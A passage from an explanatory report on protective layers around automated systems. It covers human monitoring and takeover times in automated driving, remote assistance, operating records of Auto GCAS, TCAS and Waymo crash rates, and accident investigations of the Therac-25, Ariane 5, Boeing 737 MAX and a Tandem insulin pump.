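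Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants and relied on other people's studies. Later research on pilots supports part of the argument. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014), which quotes the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner, reports that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the critical thinking they need in unexpected situations.

### Watching for rare hazards

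*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) tested drivers' attention in a simulator. The car drove itself for 40 minutes while participants watched for hazards. Their reactions slowed, and by the end they detected 30 percent fewer hazards than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also found the task demanding and stressful.

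The same researchers then asked 60 licensed drivers to distinguish vehicles that had stopped safely at junctions from vehicles that stuck out dangerously into their lane. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports that accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent over 40 minutes. In the first 10 minutes, drivers were right at best about 88 percent of the time. If a safety driver did as well on the road, their probability of failure on demand would be about 12 percent, so they would catch about seven of every eight dangers that the automation missed. That would be a useful reduction, but far from the one failure in 10,000 demands that engineers might expect of a simple guard.

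Safety drivers could perform worse on real roads than participants do in a simulator, because researchers have to show participants enough hazards in 40 minutes to measure their responses, while a safety driver may go weeks without seeing one. They could also perform better, because a mistake in a simulator can't hurt anyone.

### Following a machine that is wrong

People may also stop checking for themselves when a machine usually does it for them. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students carried out simplified flying tasks. They tracked a moving target, reported their position on a map and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

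The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed only 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them although the instruments showed something else. They believed the aid was fallible and thought, on average, that it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent.

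The aid still improved overall performance. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. However, the student and the aid were not independent layers. Both missed 2.4 percent of events, nearly 14 times the roughly 0.2 percent expected if they had been independent, because the students looked less carefully when they had an aid. Separately written programs fail together because the same inputs are hard for each of them to handle, whereas here the presence of the aid made the students less reliable.

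Professional pilots make similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Almost all of them shut down an engine anyway, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

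### How long drivers take to resume control

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied 26 drivers in a simulator in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*. The drivers either monitored the car or read a newspaper until a prompt to take over, with no emergency on the road. At 70 miles per hour, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers took longer when reading, and their times varied more.

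*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean takeover time across all experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but the means for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this spread reflects how urgent the takeover was. Drivers who have more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position, so the 25.7 seconds in the Southampton experiment does not show that anyone needed that long. However, Eriksson warns that drivers given too little time for a routine handover may swerve or brake harshly.

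The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is a poor basis for a safety argument. Accidents depend on the slowest drivers, such as one who has fallen asleep, and the averages left out participants who did not react at all. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and drivers who take over quickly may do so clumsily. Of the 520 average times, 486 came from conditions in which the car asked the driver to take over, so the research provides much more evidence about drivers on standby than about monitors who must notice for themselves that the automation has missed something.

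### The distance a takeover uses up

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 150 metres during a five-second takeover. If the driver then brakes at 6 m/s², as the taxi in the earlier braking example did, the car needs another 75 metres to stop.

| Takeover time | Distance before the driver has control | Distance including a full stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds (average in Zhang and colleagues) | 82 m | 157 m |
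| 5 seconds | 150 m | 225 m |
| 10 seconds | 300 m | 375 m |
| 25.7 seconds (slowest in Eriksson and Stanton) | 771 m | 846 m |

Most experiments warn drivers seven seconds before they would reach the obstacle, according to *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022). At 30 m/s that is 210 metres, which is enough for a driver with the average takeover time but not for one who takes five seconds and so has only 60 metres left.

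The car also has to detect the obstacle from that far away. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) treats 200 metres as a range that current lidar can achieve. If a car requests a takeover at that distance, the driver has about 4.2 seconds before it is too late to stop. A driver who takes five seconds hits the obstacle at 17 m/s (62 km/h), unless they can steer around it. A car can give much more notice of something already on its map, such as the end of the motorway, but none of an obstacle it fails to detect.

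### What helps, and by how much

Pipkorn and colleagues tested earlier warnings on a test track with 48 Volvo employees. Some drove with adaptive cruise control, which handles only speed and distance. The others thought the car was driving itself, but a person in the back seat was controlling it with a hidden steering wheel and pedals. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary balloon car about three seconds ahead. In the cars that seemed to drive themselves, the system had issued a takeover request either 9 or 18 seconds before the possible collision, so drivers had time to put down what they were doing and take the wheel before the obstacle appeared.

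None of the 33 takeovers ended in a crash. Drivers with the 18-second warning began braking earliest, some before they could see the obstacle. In an earlier study of the same situation, about a third of drivers crashed after supervising a nearly perfect assistance system that gave no warning. This comparison is across two studies, and 33 successful takeovers cannot rule out a crash rate of up to about 9 percent, but the difference is large enough to suggest that early warnings matter a great deal. However, the car can only give such a warning if it has information about the obstacle. At 30 m/s, an 18-second warning requires that information from 540 metres away, and in this case the obstacle was behind another vehicle.

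Other changes save less time. In the direct comparisons that Zhang and colleagues collected, drivers were about 1 second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and 1.3 seconds slower when holding a device such as a phone. A sound or vibration saved 1.4 seconds compared with a visual signal alone, but in a statistical model of all the studies, adding a sound saved only about half a second. Drivers who could anticipate the request were about half a second faster, which gives some support to graded warnings, in which a mild alert comes before the urgent one.

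Driver monitoring could help determine when a car should warn the driver or slow down. In one simulator experiment, researchers classified drivers by where they looked while the car drove itself. Those in the high-risk group went on to react late and were more likely to respond inappropriately. A camera can therefore identify some unprepared drivers, but to make them safer, the car must also respond, for example by leaving automated mode.

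Training only partly reduces automation bias. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka explained to some of them how people over-rely on automated aids. Those students followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary training. The explanation did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid gave no alert. Telling students they must verify every instruction, displaying the word "Verify", and adding a second crew member had no significant effect on either kind of error.

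### Driving and advising from a distance

Remote drivers see the road after a delay, and the vehicle takes more time to carry out their commands. In the trial described in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), a car took up to 750 milliseconds to follow a steering command, and the researchers considered it safe only below 20 km/h. A car at that speed travels about 4 metres in 750 milliseconds, while one at 30 m/s (108 km/h) travels more than 22 metres. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), operators without steering assistance had trouble even at a walking pace of 1.2 m/s. With a delay of 500 milliseconds, their vehicle crossed the edge of its lane by an average of 15 centimetres on a banked road.

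Better operator training cannot fully solve this problem. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) replaced the human driver with a simulated controller that always reacted the same way, and the controller's lane keeping still became unstable as delays increased. Varying delays are harder to handle than small, steady ones, according to research reviewed in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026). Remote drivers also cannot feel the vehicle move. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) found in data from Las Vegas that having to rely on visual information instead affected how drivers perceived and controlled the vehicle.

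These limits explain why some companies use remote staff mainly as advisers. Waymo says its staff have never driven its taxis remotely on US roads (Reuters, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). Some can prompt a stopped taxi to move forward at 2 miles per hour, but Waymo says they have done so only in training. Tesla lets staff drive remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort (TechYes, 2026).

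Advice is less sensitive to delay, so one person can help several vehicles. Colley and colleagues tested this with 23 people who had no experience of the job. The participants guided one to four simulated vehicles through roadworks by placing points, drawing a path or choosing from paths that the vehicle suggested. All the requests arrived together, and participants had 120 seconds to resolve them. With more vehicles, they left more requests unresolved. With four vehicles instead of one, the vehicles' average distance from the centre of the lane was about 25 percent greater, and participants' workload ratings rose from 5.5 to 9.5 on a 20-point scale.

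Choosing a suggested path gave the best results, but it may encourage automation bias, because the person sees only solutions that the machine has proposed. The simulation included no communication delay, and the vehicles avoided collisions themselves, so the job could be harder in practice. Regular staff, however, would have more experience.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for every 43. Chinese regulators long required about one for every three, according to Human Progress (2026), which takes Waymo's figures as evidence that its vehicles seldom need help. That inference is reasonable for an ordinary day, but if a power cut left a tenth of the fleet needing help at once, 70 people would face 300 requests. That is more than four each, which is beyond the range that Colley and colleagues tested. Waymo's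 staffing ratio is therefore safe only if vehicles can wait for help somewhere harmless.

Vibration alerts may help staff keep track of several vehicles. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people who supervised ground and aerial vehicles reported better awareness with vibration alerts than with a visual display alone, and no increase in workload. However, the study measured awareness with a rating scale, and people can feel well informed while overlooking something.

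An adviser can also make a vehicle less safe by giving it a wrong answer. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven US operators of automated vehicles about their remote staff. Every company said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but a federal investigation involving a Waymo taxi and a school bus in Austin casts doubt on this. Delays also differed between companies, and no common standard defines when a delay is unsafe.

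### When a person counts as a protective layer

A designer can count on a person only if slow responders, as well as average ones, have time to act, either because the danger develops slowly or because the machine reliably warns them early. The person also needs information that does not come from the component that may be wrong. A remote adviser who sees only the taxi's local model will miss the same pedestrian as the taxi, while one with live video might see the pedestrian. The person must also practise regularly, including on cases where the automation gives bad advice, and someone must measure how often they succeed, as engineers would for any other layer.

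A safety pilot on a test flight can meet these conditions, but a commuter who is reading when the car fails to detect an obstacle at 108 km/h does not meet the first. Such differences are one reason the hierarchy of controls that the York engineers apply ranks instructions to people below engineered barriers.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) warns against treating people only as a source of error. It argues that their ability to vary what they do is an asset, and that few of the usual remedies, such as training and procedures, would work without it. The experiments above could easily underestimate this asset because researchers chose the failures in advance and knew the correct response. These experiments do not measure how often people deal with something that no designer thought of.

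A person who has little chance of preventing an accident can still be convenient to blame for it. For example, a company that gives a driver two seconds to respond can say that a human was in charge, although the average driver needs longer. Critics call the human's position in such cases a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Bainbridge had already described monitoring as a boring but very responsible job that offers no opportunity to acquire or maintain the skills it requires.

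There is also little evidence that the prospect of blame makes people better monitors. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make professional pilots feel accountable for their performance in simulated flights, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people. To judge whether an operator deserves blame, investigators could put other trained operators in the same situation in a simulator, without telling them what will happen. If most of them also fail, the mistake was in a design that relied on the operator.

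## Operating records of guarded systems

Operating records can include hazards that nobody thought to test, because a protective layer in ordinary service has to deal with whatever happens, not just the failures researchers choose for an experiment. But the records usually don't show what would have happened without the layer. Engineers need some idea of this to credit the layer with preventing harm, and it becomes harder to establish as the guarded system gets more complicated.

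### Pulling up at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground and pulls it up. This can happen when the pilot has fainted under high g-forces, become disoriented or concentrated too long on a target. According to Defence Blog, the system acts without any action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it.

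According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system with Lockheed Martin, the software takes the aircraft's position from GPS, predicts its path and compares that path with a stored digital map of the terrain. It starts a recovery at the last moment when the aircraft can still miss the ground.

Engineers can calculate that instant from simple physics. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second, and can pull up with a steady acceleration of 40 m/s² perpendicular to its path. It follows an arc with a radius of 250²/40, or about 1,560 metres, and loses about 1,560 × (1 − cos 45°) = 460 metres of height before levelling out. A guard that acted two seconds sooner would start the recovery about 350 metres higher.

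Those two seconds matter because fighter pilots dive at targets and fly low on purpose. A guard that activated earlier would interrupt many attacks that the pilot was about to end safely, and pilots might start to override it. The U.S. Air Force therefore requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision.

Because the guard acts late, its record is also easier to interpret. If it intervenes when almost no time is left and the pilot is not pulling up, a crash would have been almost certain without it. In the first save, in 2014, the system pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. A guard that acted earlier would have intervened more often, but in many of those cases the pilot would have recovered anyway.

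By July 2020, AFRL had credited Auto GCAS with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a later count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, or about one aircraft a year since 2014. That rate is plausible given the earlier losses. DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012) reports that 34 US Air Force F-16s flew into the ground between 1992 and 2004, or 2.6 a year, killing 24 people.

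The system's failure rate is less clear. An AFRL specialist said that it had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16 versions that carry it, and AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says it can prevent 98 percent of deaths from such collisions. Neither AFRL nor Lockheed Martin reports how many protected aircraft hit the ground anyway alongside the number of saves. Even if none did, 12 successes in 12 emergencies would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the system works in at least 78 percent of such emergencies.

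They also give no rate of nuisance activations, in which the system pulls up even though the pilot is in control. Flight tests before the system entered service included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. These tested the recovery manoeuvre many times, but test pilots provoke activations on purpose, so the count is not an estimate of how often the system would interrupt an ordinary flight.

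Auto GCAS guards against an unusually simple hazard. The ground does not move, engineers can map it before take-off, and conventional instruments measure the few quantities needed to calculate the distance to it. One kind of recovery works in nearly every case. Other aircraft are harder to avoid, and AFRL attributes about 24 percent of F-16 losses to mid-air collisions. In 2017, AFRL successfully flight-tested a combined system against both hazards, but could not put it into service for lack of a suitable encrypted data link for aircraft to exchange their positions.

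### Advice that pilots have to follow

Airliners already exchange such information through transponders, devices that reply to radio signals from other aircraft. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) uses the replies to estimate when another aircraft will come closest. If the two are likely to pass too close to each other, it advises the pilots to climb or descend, usually less than a minute before the aircraft would meet. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. TCAS cannot detect aircraft that lack a working transponder.

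Mid-air collisions between airliners are too rare to measure the benefit of TCAS by counting them, so engineers simulate large numbers of encounters with and without it. European simulation studies have estimated that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about five. The result depends on how the simulation assumes pilots will respond, and real pilots often respond differently. Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found in radar recordings from near Boston that about a quarter of pilots advised to climb had descended instead.

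The benefit of TCAS depends heavily on how often pilots follow it. Suppose that it would prevent 95 percent of collisions if pilots always followed it, but they follow it only 80 percent of the time and it does nothing otherwise. It then prevents 76 percent of collisions and reduces the risk about fourfold instead of twentyfold. Better software that prevented 99 percent of collisions when pilots followed it would raise the reduction only to about fivefold.

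Ignoring TCAS advice can also do harm. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. The Tupolev's TCAS then issued an instruction to climb, and the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the controller's late instruction might have kept them apart.

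International rules now make clear that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, and some newer airliners can fly the avoidance manoeuvre automatically. Researchers have proved theorems about TCAS's successor, ACAS X, but it is too new for its service record to confirm what simulations predict.

### Crash rates of driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has to avoid far more kinds of harm than Auto GCAS or TCAS. Waymo regularly publishes its mileage and compares its crashes on ordinary streets, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

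| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals in the last column are calculated from the numbers of crashes, assuming that the crashes are independent and the benchmark is exact. The interval for serious injuries is wide because it is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counts a crash in this category only if it can obtain a police report that confirms the injury. Two more crashes in this category would lower the reduction from 95 to about 91 percent.

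Waymo employees did much of the research behind these figures, although their methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data. The most useful independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans.

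Until June 2025, companies had to report even minor scrapes to the federal regulator, while human drivers often do not report theirs to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes reported by several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. Sixty-four of Waymo's driverless crashes met or possibly met this test, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent). For crashes with injuries, it was 81 percent lower (68 to 89 percent).

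Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 3 percent higher in Austin, where the company had driven relatively little. The study's analysis is independent, but the mileage came from Waymo and the crash descriptions came from the operators.

Teoh and colleagues found that the taxis ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of the taxis 40 percent less often, but this result is uncertain enough to be compatible with no difference. If the taxis often braked hard for no reason, they would probably be hit from behind more often than human drivers are. The study found no such excess, although this does not rule out some needless braking.

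### Are the comparisons fair?

The two studies use very different benchmarks for human drivers. Waymo's is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.49. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes, and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they make Waymo's advantage larger.

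Comparing Waymo's rate of 0.67 with the lower benchmark gives a reduction of 55 percent. This comparison mixes different years and is biased against Waymo, whose count includes minor injuries that the police would probably never hear about. The evidence that Waymo's taxis have fewer injury crashes than human drivers is therefore strong, but the exact size of the difference depends on the benchmark.

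Empty taxis account for part of the difference in injuries, since nobody inside can be hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 taxis were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined federal crash reports from all operators and found that someone was injured in 66 percent of crashes with human drivers, 28 percent of those with driverless vehicles and 44 percent of those with occupied driverless vehicles. Empty vehicles explain about 42 percent of the gap between human-driven and driverless vehicles. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, but the injury figures still include the effect of empty vehicles.

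Jang also found a reason to be careful with the operators' descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but a language model that read the descriptions reached the same conclusion in only 7 of them. The contact records alone still support the finding that automated vehicles seldom run into others. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, while human drivers struck others as often as they were struck.

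Teoh and colleagues warn that crashing less often than humans does not make a vehicle "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder benchmark, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. The results also do not extend to other operators. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the other companies publish no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

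These figures measure Waymo's whole operation. The learned driver, the layer that checks its paths, the remote staff, the choice of streets and obedience to speed limits may all contribute, and a crash rate doesn't show how much each one does. The checking layer might prevent a crash every day or almost never do anything useful. Waymo could estimate its effect by simulating what would have happened if the taxi had followed the paths the layer rejected, and publish how often it rejects one. This problem hardly arises with Auto GCAS, because the guard acts alone and only when a crash is imminent.

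### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes alone. A fleet must drive about 3/*r* miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its fatal crash rate is no higher than *r* per mile. If crashes are independent, a fleet with a rate of *r* would drive that far without a fatal crash only e<sup>−3</sup>, or 5 percent, of the time. The same rule gives the number of failure-free tests needed for a protective layer.

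People often set *r* to the number of deaths per mile on all US roads. In 2023 this was 1.26 per 100 million miles, which gives a required distance of about 240 million miles. The rate has since fallen, according to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), so the required distance has grown.

| Period | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
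|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.26 | 238 million |
| 2024 | 1.19 | 252 million |
| 2025 (estimate) | 1.10 | 272 million |
| January–June 2026 (estimate) | 1.02 | 294 million |

The newest rate comes from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026). It covers only the first half of the year, when the death rate is usually lower, so the 2025 figure is the better benchmark for now.

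Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost equal the 272 million required for 2025, but a single death raises the requirement to about 430 million. The fleet has since been involved in at least one death. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car struck a man in Dallas in August, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. This does not suggest that the taxi caused his death, but a comparison that counts deaths involving human drivers regardless of fault must also count this one.

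The national rate is also a poor match for city taxis because it includes rural roads and motorways, and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 involvements of human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of city driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. With this benchmark, a fleet without a fatal crash would need about 136 million miles, roughly half the distance needed with the national rate.

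Driving records are still too short to show that a fleet meets stricter targets. Showing that a fleet is at most a tenth as deadly as the 2025 average would take 2.7 billion miles without a death. Showing that it meets the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without one. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is 60 billion miles, more than 200 times what Waymo has driven.

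All these calculations assume that the fleet stays the same, but Waymo changes its software and hardware. The company acknowledges that its 271.3 million miles combine many versions, but argues that most of the miles are recent and that it evaluates each new version before release. The argument depends heavily on that evaluation, because an operating record applies to a new version only if there are good reasons to think that version is at least as safe.

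### What crash counts leave out

Crash rates leave out some failures of driverless taxis, such as running a red light on an empty street or blocking a fire engine, which may contribute to a death. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the taxi, because police data do not count vehicles that nothing touched. For example, it omits a crash in which a taxi stops suddenly and two cars behind it swerve into each other.

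Bloomfield and Rushby trace many system failures to drawing the boundary of the system too narrowly. Measuring safety by crash rate draws that boundary around the vehicle and leaves out the fire service and other drivers. Operators could report other harms separately, for example as minutes of delay to emergency vehicles or traffic violations per million miles. These measures would need their own benchmarks, since human drivers also block fire engines and run red lights.

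Crash rates can also hide a fault that a whole fleet shares. Human drivers make mistakes largely independently, but thousands of taxis may run the same software. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost its entire fleet because of one such fault. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that taxis had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. The confidence intervals for crash rates do not account for this dependence.

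Suppose a combination of events that occurs on average once in ten years, such as a power cut during a storm, would make 200 taxis crash on the same day. The long-run average is 20 crashes a year, but there is a 61 percent chance that the first five years contain none. In that case, the fleet's five-year record would look as good as if the fault did not exist, however many miles the taxis drove.

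Driving in new places may reveal such faults sooner than driving more in familiar ones. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's taxis keep meeting unexpected situations as the company expands to 15 US cities. Entering one city at a time, with few vehicles at first, limits how many taxis can make the same new mistake before someone notices it.

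## Accident investigations of faults that crossed protective layers

An accident investigation covers far fewer events than a crash rate, but it can trace a single fault through every layer it passed. Five cases show the main ways faults get through. Four involve conventional software: a radiation therapy machine, a rocket, an airliner and an insulin pump. Only the fifth, an Uber test car, had an AI controller. The conventional cases still matter because the layers around an AI controller usually consist of conventional software, hardware and people.

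| How harm got past the layers | Cases |
|---|---|
| The company removed a layer | Therac-25, Uber |
| The layers were identical | Ariane 5 |
| The layers shared an input or a resource | Boeing 737 MAX, Tandem insulin pump |
| Engineers disabled a layer because it conflicted with another | Uber |
| Designers assumed that a person would cope | Therac-25, Boeing 737 MAX, Uber |

### A layer removed: the Therac-25

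The Therac-25 treated cancer with either an electron beam or X-rays. Between 1985 and 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation. The fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), reconstructs the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

X-ray treatment needs about 100 times as much beam current as electron treatment, because a filter in the beam absorbs so much of the output. A turntable moves the filter into the beam for X-rays and out of it for electrons. If the machine fires the X-ray current while the filter is out of the beam, the patient receives a huge dose. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits prevented this. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), replaced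 many of these safeguards with software checks.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, selected X-rays by mistake, corrected the entry to electrons and quickly confirmed the rest of the prescription. The software took about eight seconds to set several magnets one after another, but checked for corrections only while setting the first. A correction made after that could therefore move the turntable to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings.

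The remaining layers did not prevent the overdose. The intense beam saturated the radiation detectors, and the console showed a dose of 6 units instead of the prescribed 202. The operator was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to continue and the machine fired again. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same fault gave another patient at the clinic a fatal overdose.

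AECL had carried out a hazard analysis in 1983. Its fault tree included the event "Computer selects wrong mode" and gave it a probability of four in a billion, without justification. The analysis considered hardware faults in the computer but excluded any remaining programming errors. Analysts could have found the path to the overdoses without discovering the flaw in the magnet routine, just by assuming that the software could be wrong and asking what else would stop the beam.

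The Therac-20 is an unusually good comparison because it had the same software fault as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers sometimes tripped three times a week when new students used it. A physicist there traced the trips to the students' unusual ways of editing entries, which activated the fault. The protective circuits kept the beam off, so no patient was in danger. Leveson and Turner describe how AECL later added a circuit to the Therac-25 that stops the beam after a single excessive pulse. The Therac-25 accidents are therefore evidence for independent protective layers as well as for better hazard analysis.

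### Identical layers: Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in June 1996, less than 40 seconds after its main engine started. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to two inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other was on standby to take over if the first failed. They had identical hardware and software.

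Both inertial reference units on Ariane 5 ran a routine for aligning their sensors before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but a requirement left over from Ariane 4 kept it running for about 40 seconds of flight. One of its values depended on horizontal speed, which built up five times as fast as on Ariane 4. The value grew too large for the 16-bit format the software converted it to, and the standby unit shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

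The specification required a unit to shut down after any software exception. This makes sense for a random hardware fault, which is unlikely to affect both units at once, but not for a design error that both contain. The Board attributed the rule to the Ariane programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures.

The rocket was lost even though the units and the switching arrangement followed their specifications. Nobody was hurt, and the self-destruct system, another protective layer, worked as intended. The loss is a clear counterexample to the idea that a system is safe if each layer meets its specification. It is weaker evidence against layers in general, because the two units were identical.

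Engineers analyzing the software had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error. They protected four but left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor, because they believed that physical limits or large margins made those three safe. There is no evidence that they checked this belief against any trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' requirements.

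A hazard analysis could have found this path to failure by asking what would happen if both units stopped in flight and whether the old margins still applied to the new rocket. A realistic test could also have found it. The engineers had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but decided in 1992 to use software models instead. After the accident, simulations with the units' software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the corrective measures included preventing a detected fault from shutting down the processor and reviewing how the rocket handled double failures.

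### A shared input: the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. A flight-control function called MCAS was designed to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Indonesian flight, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down even though the wing was not close to stalling.

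The pilots, the last layer of protection, could counteract MCAS with switches on the control column, or stop it completely by cutting power to the motor that moved the horizontal tail. Boeing's hazard assessment had considered unintended activation of MCAS and assumed that pilots would respond correctly. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had not reproduced the failure of the angle sensor. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor that activated MCAS also triggered a stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays disagree, which made the danger harder for the pilots to understand.

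On the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same problem, cut the power to the tail motor and landed safely. But one success does not show that pilots are reliable enough to be an airliner's last protective layer.

Bloomfield and Rushby count the MCAS crashes as failures of the whole system, not just of a component. A better hazard analysis could have found the fault's path by tracing everything the failed sensor would affect, including the pilots' displays. Boeing had already listed the hazard but overestimated how well the pilots would deal with it. Its redesign compares readings from both sensors and prevents MCAS from activating repeatedly for the same event.

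### A shared resource: an insulin pump's battery

In February 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care released a new version of the iPhone app that lets people view and partly control its insulin pump. The pump and the phone are separate devices with separate batteries, but crashes in the app could still stop the pump. This version could crash repeatedly, and the phone's operating system automatically relaunched it each time. According to the US medical device regulator's notice, *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* (FDA, 2024), this cycle caused excessive Bluetooth communication that could drain the pump's battery. The pump could then shut down early and stop delivering insulin.

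The communication itself used up a resource the pump needed, so the fault could affect the pump without a wrong dose command crossing the interface. Relaunching a crashed program is normally a protective measure, but here it kept the fault going.

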